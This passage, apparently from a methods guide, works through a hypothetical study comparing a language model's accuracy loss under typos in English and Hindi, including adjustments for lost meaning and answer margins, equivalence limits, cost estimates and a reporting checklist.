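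The study's main comparison is the difference between the two languages' losses at one typo per ten words, averaged over the four tasks. Comparisons on individual tasks or with fewer typos are exploratory.

### What would count as brittleness

Suppose the model loses 4.1 points in English and 8.5 in Hindi at the heavier noise level. The difference of 4.4 points is well outside the margin of error, but part of it may come from lost meaning and narrower margins.

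Native readers restore one randomly damaged version of each item, and the model answers the restored text. Accuracy on the restored text is lower than on the clean text by 0.4 points in English and 1.0 points in Hindi. The loss due to misreading is therefore 3.7 points in English and 7.5 points in Hindi.

The researchers then use the second clean run to sort items by how securely the model answered them. Mathematics items have no option probabilities, so the researchers sort those by the share of correct answers over several clean runs.

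| Answer on clean text | Share of English items | Share of Hindi items | Misreading loss, English | Misreading loss, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 15% | 25% | −10 points | −10 points |
| Right by a narrow margin | 15% | 25% | 30 points | 34 points |
| Right by a wide margin | 70% | 50% | 1 point | 3 points |

The negative losses mean that some wrong answers became right. Weighting the Hindi losses by the English shares shows what Hindi would lose if the model were as sure of its answers there as in English:

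0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × 34 + 0.70 × 3 = 5.7 points

Lost meaning accounts for 0.6 points of the original 4.4-point difference, and differences in how securely the model answered account for 1.8. The remaining 2.0 points are evidence of brittleness. If repeating the bootstrap for this adjusted difference gives a margin of ±1.6 points, the interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6. The model would then be more brittle in Hindi, though perhaps by too little to matter.

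Because the adjustment for margins may remove some real brittleness, the study should also report the 3.8-point difference in misreading before the adjustment.

The researchers could conclude that the languages are equally robust only if the whole interval lay between −2 and +2 points, the limits they chose at the start. A non-significant result is not enough, because an interval from −1 to +4, for example, would leave the question open. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes such limits in advance when testing whether a model's behaviour has changed.

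### What it costs and what to cut

A more ambitious version of the study might test four typo types separately, at three rates, in eight languages, on four tasks, with three draws and 900 items:

4 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 3 × 900 = 1,036,800 prompts for each model

At 500 tokens per prompt and $2 per million tokens, this costs about $1,000. Having the model write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, at $10 per million, adds about $21,000. Small open models are much cheaper to run. Romanou and colleagues estimate that running the open models in *Brittlebench* took about 300 hours in total on a single graphics processor.

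The design for two languages leaves out what its question does not require:

| Cut | Damaged prompts left | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|
| Two languages instead of eight | 259,200 | Conclusions about other languages |
| One mixture of typos instead of four separate types | 64,800 | A precise comparison of typo types |
| Two rates instead of three | 43,200 | Results for a third level of damage |

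The last cut does little harm, because the clean text is a third point for checking whether loss grows in proportion to the number of typos.

If the budget is still too small, the researchers should reduce the number of draws per item before they reduce the number of items. With 900 damaged prompts for one task and language, they can test 900 items once or 300 items three times. The standard error of the loss is 1.1 points with 900 items and 1.5 points with 300. Dropping a whole task saves a quarter of the prompts, but it removes a quarter of the items and makes the result less general.

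The two clean runs add 14,400 prompts and the restored texts 7,200, for a total of 64,800. The readers' time costs far more than running the prompts, since restoring 7,200 texts at two minutes each takes 240 hours, or $6,000 at $25 an hour. Restoring a random quarter of the items would save most of that but double the margin of error for misreading. The researchers could run the cheaper parts first and pay for restoration only if performance drops clearly more in Hindi than in English.

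### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is a file with the clean, damaged and restored text of every item and the model's answer to each. Other researchers can then calculate any measure of loss, including ones the original study did not use. Chandrahas had only the models' overall scores and could not use a paired test. The paper itself needs much less:

| What to report | What readers can check with it |
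|---|---|
| Model version, temperature, prompts and typo program | Whether they can repeat the study |
| Number of items and passages, and how many the researchers dropped | Whether the intervals treat related items correctly |
| Typos per item, share of words and characters damaged, and change in tokens | Whether one language received more damage |
| Chance level, and accuracy on both clean runs and at each level of damage | Whether the ranking depends on the measure of loss |
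| Flips in each direction, including those between the clean runs | How precise the loss is and how much changes without typos |
| Difference between the losses, in points and log-odds, with intervals | Whether the languages differ by enough to matter |
| Restored accuracy, and the difference before and after adjusting for margins | How much of the difference could be brittleness |
| Number of comparisons, and which ones the researchers chose in advance | How likely the findings are to be chance |
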